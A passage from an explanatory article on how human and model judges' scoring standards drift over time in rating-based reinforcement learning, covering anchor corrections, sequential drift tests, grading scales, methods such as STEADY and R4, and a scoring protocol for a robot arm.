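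Before the correction, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month, and the rise was significant for seventeen of the eighteen models. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

The test is convincing because the correction came from one set of votes and was applied to another. The correction worked because the drift was largely the same for all the models. One person's drift may be less uniform, for example if they have become stricter only about glancing touches. The correction also drew on over a million votes. On the other hand, the Arena's anchors were looser than recorded clips, since the models were fixed but people kept asking them new questions. Chen and colleagues note that fixed pairs of questions and answers would be a stricter anchor.

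They also warn against removing all drift. If people's needs have really grown, a measure of current satisfaction should show it, so they recommend reporting both raw and corrected figures. The same applies to a robot's owner who now wants more from its arm.

### Noticing that the judge has changed

The more sessions a project checks the anchors after, the more likely it is to get a false alarm by chance. If the test wrongly signals a change 5 per cent of the time, an unchanged judge has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in twenty sessions.

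*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem for language models that judge other models. The system keeps a set of anchors with fixed human labels, and the current judge rescores one of them at regular intervals. A change in the product under test cannot affect these scores, so if they shift, the judge has changed.

The test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor score by

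1 + λ × (usual gap − new gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet. This version is a bet that the judge has become harsher, and a second is a bet that the judge has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Li runs ten such bets, two for each of five criteria, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent, no matter how often anyone checks the stakes.

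In simulated monitoring runs of 1,200 items, Li replaced the judge with a newer version that scored most criteria 0.02 to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Anchors in the set | How often the judge rescored one | Change detected, assistant answers | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Every 5 items | 100% | 83% |

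An ordinary test repeated after every anchor score raised false alarms in 75 per cent of unchanged streams of assistant answers and 67 per cent of unchanged streams of summaries.

Even with the largest set, detection took a median of about 500 items on the assistant answers, or 100 anchor scores. An artificial shift of 0.25 took 120 items to detect, or 24 anchor scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, this suggests that a project could detect a shift of two or three points within a couple of sessions, but might finish training without detecting a shift of half a point. The comparison with human judges is rough because their noise is different and they may remember the anchors.

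### What to ask the judge for

| Answer | What it keeps | What it loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Whether the clip is acceptable | Differences among good clips and among bad ones | One clip to watch |
| Three to seven described grades | Acceptability and rough distance | Differences within a grade | One clip, plus writing the descriptions |
| Score from 0 to 10 | Small differences, if the judge is steady enough | Exact repeatability | One clip, and hardly more time than good or bad |
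| Comparison | Order, whatever the judge's severity that day | Distance, and whether either clip is acceptable | Two clips |

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) timed 20 people who spent half an hour labelling clips good or bad and half an hour comparing pairs of clips. The participants gave 14.03 labels a minute but 8.7 comparisons. With Cheetah, a simulated running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a label, mainly because many pairs looked very similar. Participants found comparisons more demanding but liked the two methods equally.

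A finer scale takes almost no extra time. The crowdworkers who watched Yu and colleagues' robot took an average of 29 minutes 22 seconds to give 200 good-or-bad labels and 29 minutes 56 seconds to give 200 scores from 0 to 10.

A score with eleven options also gives more information than a good-or-bad label, though less than the number of options suggests. Eleven equally likely scores could carry 3.5 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If quality has a variance of 9.17 and the judge's noise is 1.6 points, as in an earlier example, a score gives about 1.1 bits of information on quality. A good-or-bad label based on the same impression gives about half a bit.

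An intermediate number of grades probably works best. In another of White and colleagues' experiments, one expert trained Cheetah with every number of grades from two to eight. Three to seven worked better than two or eight, but the only rater was a member of the research team, and there were only three runs for each number. With simulated ratings, more grades helped one robot and hurt another. In a study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people chose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from four to twelve.

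Coarser answers are easier to give consistently, as the repeated robot clips showed. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs a national test of school pupils, expects close to 100 per cent agreement on a simple two-point mathematics question but accepts 60 per cent on a complex six-point writing task.

Comparing attempts cancels out the judge's severity, but it also removes any information about how good the attempts are overall. A judge can call one of two attempts better, or call them equal, whether both are hopeless or both are excellent. White and colleagues point out that a learner trained this way has no measure of how close it is to the person's goal.

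Chen and colleagues suggest asking the judge for a forced choice and a separate verdict on acceptability. The choice gives a steady ranking, and anchors can correct the verdict. Comparisons can also link sessions directly, for example by showing the judge a clip from session 5 beside one from session 18.

### Standardising within a session

A simple way to remove a judge's habits is to convert each score into a z-score:

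z = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

*ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, converts each rater's scores to z-scores, so a negative score means that the rater scored an answer below their own average. This suits its purpose because the raters saw answers from all five sources being compared, and only the differences between sources mattered.

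When a robot arm is learning, standardising scores within a session removes the arm's progress from them, as subtracting the session's average does. Suppose the judge's scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2 in session 3, and average 8 with a standard deviation of 1 in session 18. A score of 5 in session 3 becomes +1, while a 7 in session 18 becomes −1.

Using the anchors' average and standard deviation instead fixes this. If the anchors average 5 in session 3 and 4 in session 18, with a standard deviation of 3 both times, the early clip now gets 0 and the late one gets +1. This removes the judge's one-point shift but keeps the arm's progress.

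*Pref-GUIDE* avoids standardising by comparing scores only within short windows, but this gives no link between one session and another.

### STEADY

Yu and colleagues' algorithm STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) infers what a judge means by good and bad from the scores themselves. It assumes the scores come from two overlapping groups, one for behaviour the judge likes and one for behaviour the judge dislikes.

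1. It splits the first 20 scores at their average into a positive and a negative group.
2. It tries each new score in both groups, and keeps it in whichever one leaves the groups further apart.
3. It gives the score a weight. A score on the far side of its group's centre, away from the other group, counts for more, and one on the near side counts for less.
4. If the new score lies within three standard deviations of both centres, it generally moves the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive group.
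5. It passes the label, multiplied by the weight, to the learner as feedback.

The measure in step 2 is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one group into the other. For groups that don't overlap, it is the difference between their averages. Suppose a generous judge's positive group is 9, 9 and 10 and the negative group is 6, 7 and 7. Adding a new 7 to the positive group would leave the groups 2.1 points apart, while adding it to the negative group would leave them 2.6 apart. The second gap is larger, so the 7 counts as negative even though it is above the middle of the scale.

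Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER learner on each crowdworker's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. The return could range from −50 to 14.

| Feedback used for training | Average return compared with STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good-or-bad labels | 4.22 lower |
| Scores split at 5 | 4.99 lower |
| Raw scores minus 5 | 5.12 lower |
| Scores split at the average of a 20-score window | 6.07 lower |

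All four differences were statistically significant. The moving average did worst, even though the researchers had picked its window after trying sizes from 1 to 200. This is probably because it has the same problem as standardising. In a run of good moves, it labels the less good ones bad.

The comparison with good-or-bad labels involves two different groups of people. The other rows all use the same 45 people's scores, so the gain in those rows comes from how STEADY processes the scores. But the study lasted only half an hour, and the clips came from a robot that was not learning at the time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address changes over longer periods. STEADY also keeps its old scores, so if a judge became stricter, it would compare new scores with groups formed under the old standard. Over twenty sessions, it would be safer to correct the scores with anchors first.

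### Learning from grades

White and colleagues' method fits a reward model to grades such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". It predicts a total reward for each clip, rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1, and places boundaries between the grades to match the judge's own proportions. If the judge called half the clips bad, the lowest half of the predictions fall in the "bad" range. The probability of grade *i* for a clip with rescaled total R is proportional to

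exp[−k × (R − Bᵢ) × (R − Bᵢ₊₁)]

where Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries of that grade, and k reflects how noisy the labels are. With boundaries at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 and k = 30, a clip at 0.6 has an 88 per cent chance of being "neutral".

A judge's strictness causes trouble when it changes halfway through, because one set of boundaries then has to fit both halves. If the judge is always strict, the boundary for "good" just ends up higher. Using separate boundaries for each session would bring back the original problem, since many "good" grades in a session could mean either better clips or a lower boundary. White and colleagues list inconsistency over time, caused by tiredness or wandering attention, as future work.

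In their study, ratings produced policies similar to or better than those from comparisons, for the same amount of human time. Wu, White and colleagues improve the method in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) by also treating the grades as numbers, so that predicting 4 for a true 3 counts as a smaller mistake than predicting 1. They tested it only on simulated ratings.

Kharyal and colleagues need no boundaries at all. Their method, R4, penalises the gap between a clip's grade and its rank by predicted return. Suppose three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

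[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67

Training reduces this loss by moving the first clip's predicted return above the third's. Clips within one grade can have quite different returns.

R4 also lets the grades change during training. Early on, it uses several grades for poor behaviour, so the judge can distinguish a hopeless attempt from a slightly promising one. As the learner improves, R4 merges these into one low grade and adds new grades at the top. Kharyal and colleagues relate this to how people adjust their standards over time.

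R4 can adapt to a change in the list of grades, but it can't detect when a judge starts using "good" more strictly. The experiments with changing grades used simulated ratings, and the eight people in the human study rated a fixed set of clips. With their ratings, R4 learned faster and reached higher returns than White and colleagues' method on both tasks. The participants also found the work easy, rating the workload 2.05 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

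Liu and colleagues turn scores into comparisons but trust close ones less. If two scores differ by d points, their method treats the higher-scored clip as better with probability

1 − 1 / [2 × (d + 2)²]

This gives 94 per cent for a one-point lead and 99 per cent for a five-point lead. In simulations, it usually did better than treating every lead as certain, but the scores had noise of only about 0.6 or 0.9 points. For a judge with noise of 1.6 points and clips as varied as those above, a one-point lead is right only about 65 per cent of the time, so a real judge may need much softer labels.

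### Rubrics, examples and session design

A rubric works best when it describes things the judge can point to, such as contact with the button, because people repeat those judgments most reliably. The judge also needs examples. For each question in its national test, NCES provides 200 sample answers, from which staff choose model answers, practice sets and qualifying sets. According to NCES (2007), scoring teams also work through a calibration set at the start of each shift and after any break of more than fifteen minutes.

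Practice does not guarantee that a judge's scores will be useful. In *A Holistic Cascade System, benchmark, and Human Evaluation Protocol* (2023), raters practised on selected examples before comparing translated speech with the original, and they heard the recordings in random order. One rater still gave much the same ratings to every system, so the researchers discarded all of that person's ratings. They could do this because five people had rated each recording. A project with one judge would have to start again, so it should test the judge before reinforcement learning begins.

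Shuffling clips stops a judge's reaction to the previous clip from always pushing scores the same way, but it works only within a session, because later clips don't exist yet when the judge scores earlier ones. To compensate, the judge can occasionally score clips from all earlier sessions in one shuffled sitting. Sessions should also be short, since examiners of spoken English were more accurate in short sessions, though a session of twenty clips is unlikely to tire anyone.

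Liu and colleagues help the judge remember the standard by showing each new clip beside four old clips and their scores. Two of the old clips have similar predicted returns, and two have similar movements. The judge can change the old scores or skip a difficult clip. This probably keeps scores steadier, but Liu and colleagues did not test people without the old clips. Visible examples also can't replace hidden anchors, because a judge who copies an old score looks consistent even if their own standard has changed.

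### A protocol for twenty sessions

For the robot arm, these methods can be combined at modest cost. The judge rates how good each clip is, whatever stage of training it comes from, using six grades:

| Grade | What the clip shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | The arm does not approach the button |
| 2 | The gripper comes close but does not touch it |
| 4 | The gripper touches the button without moving it |
| 6 | The button moves less than halfway |
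| 8 | The button moves at least halfway, but not fully |
| 10 | The button goes all the way down |

Using only even scores loses little precision. The rounding adds an error of about 0.6 points, which raises the noise from 1.6 to about 1.7 points. If the judge also cares about smoothness, the rubric needs a rule or a separate score for it.

| When | What the judge scores | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|
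| Before training | 60 anchors, in each of two sittings | 120 |
| Each of the 20 sessions | 20 new clips and 20 anchors, shuffled | 800 in total |
| After session 10 | Three clips from each session so far, shuffled | 30 |
| After session 20 | Three clips from each session, shuffled | 60 |

The judge gives 1,010 scores instead of 400. At nine seconds each, roughly the crowdworkers' pace, this takes about two and a half hours instead of one.

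The 60 anchors are split into three sets of 20, and the sessions use one set each in rotation. With noise of 1.6 points and two earlier scores for each anchor, the estimate of one session's shift is accurate to about ±0.9 points. If the judge's severity varies between sessions with a standard deviation of one point, subtracting 84 per cent of each estimated shift would reduce the typical error from 1.0 to about 0.4 points. After every three sessions, when all 60 anchors have been scored again, the project compares the shift of the weaker half with that of the stronger half. The estimated difference is accurate to about ±1.0 points.

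The shuffled sittings check the whole procedure. All the scores in a sitting share one standard, so if the corrected scores from early sessions are still too high compared with those from late ones, the correction is incomplete. After session 20, this comparison of the first ten sessions with the last ten is accurate to about ±1.1 points.

The project also needs a rule for when to pause scoring. NAEP, the national test that NCES runs, mixes answers from an earlier year into the current scoring. NCES compares the old and new scores for those answers with a t statistic, which is the average difference divided by its standard error. If the result is outside −1.5 to 1.5, raters stop until the trainer and supervisor have a plan, which usually means discussing answers or retraining. With many answers, this rule would pause about 15 per cent of sessions in which the scoring is fine, or about three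 in twenty.

A looser rule suits a single judge better. The project pauses if the judge's average score for the anchors is more than 1.3 points from the reference scores in one session, or more than 0.9 points away in the same direction in two consecutive sessions. An unchanged judge would trigger a pause in fewer than 8 per cent of twenty-session projects. A lasting shift of 1.5 points would trigger one in the first session about two-thirds of the time, and a lasting shift of one point would trigger one within two sessions about 55 per cent of the time. A judge whose severity varies by a whole point would trigger a pause in almost a quarter of sessions, which suggests that the rubric or the training needs work.

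How a project samples its old items also affects these statistics. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that both exact agreement and the t statistic can mislead when people rescore a selected sample. Reweighting the results corrects their expected values, but the usual margins of error may still be wrong. The anchors for the arm should therefore be chosen by how far the button moved, not by the judge's first scores.

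When the rule calls for a pause:

1. The project keeps that session's scores out of the reward model.
2. The judge rereads the rubric and watches some example clips that are not anchors. Nobody says whether the scores were too high or too low, because examiners who hear this sometimes overcorrect.
3. In a new sitting, the judge scores another set of 20 anchors.
4. If their average is within 0.9 points of the reference scores, the judge rescores the session's new clips and training resumes.
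5. If it isn't, the judge explains what has changed.

If the judge has a good reason for the change, such as noticing that glancing touches never lead to a press, the project should adopt the new standard and have the judge rescore all 60 anchors and the old clips it affects. Subtracting a constant from every score would not help, because the judge has changed their mind about only one kind of clip.
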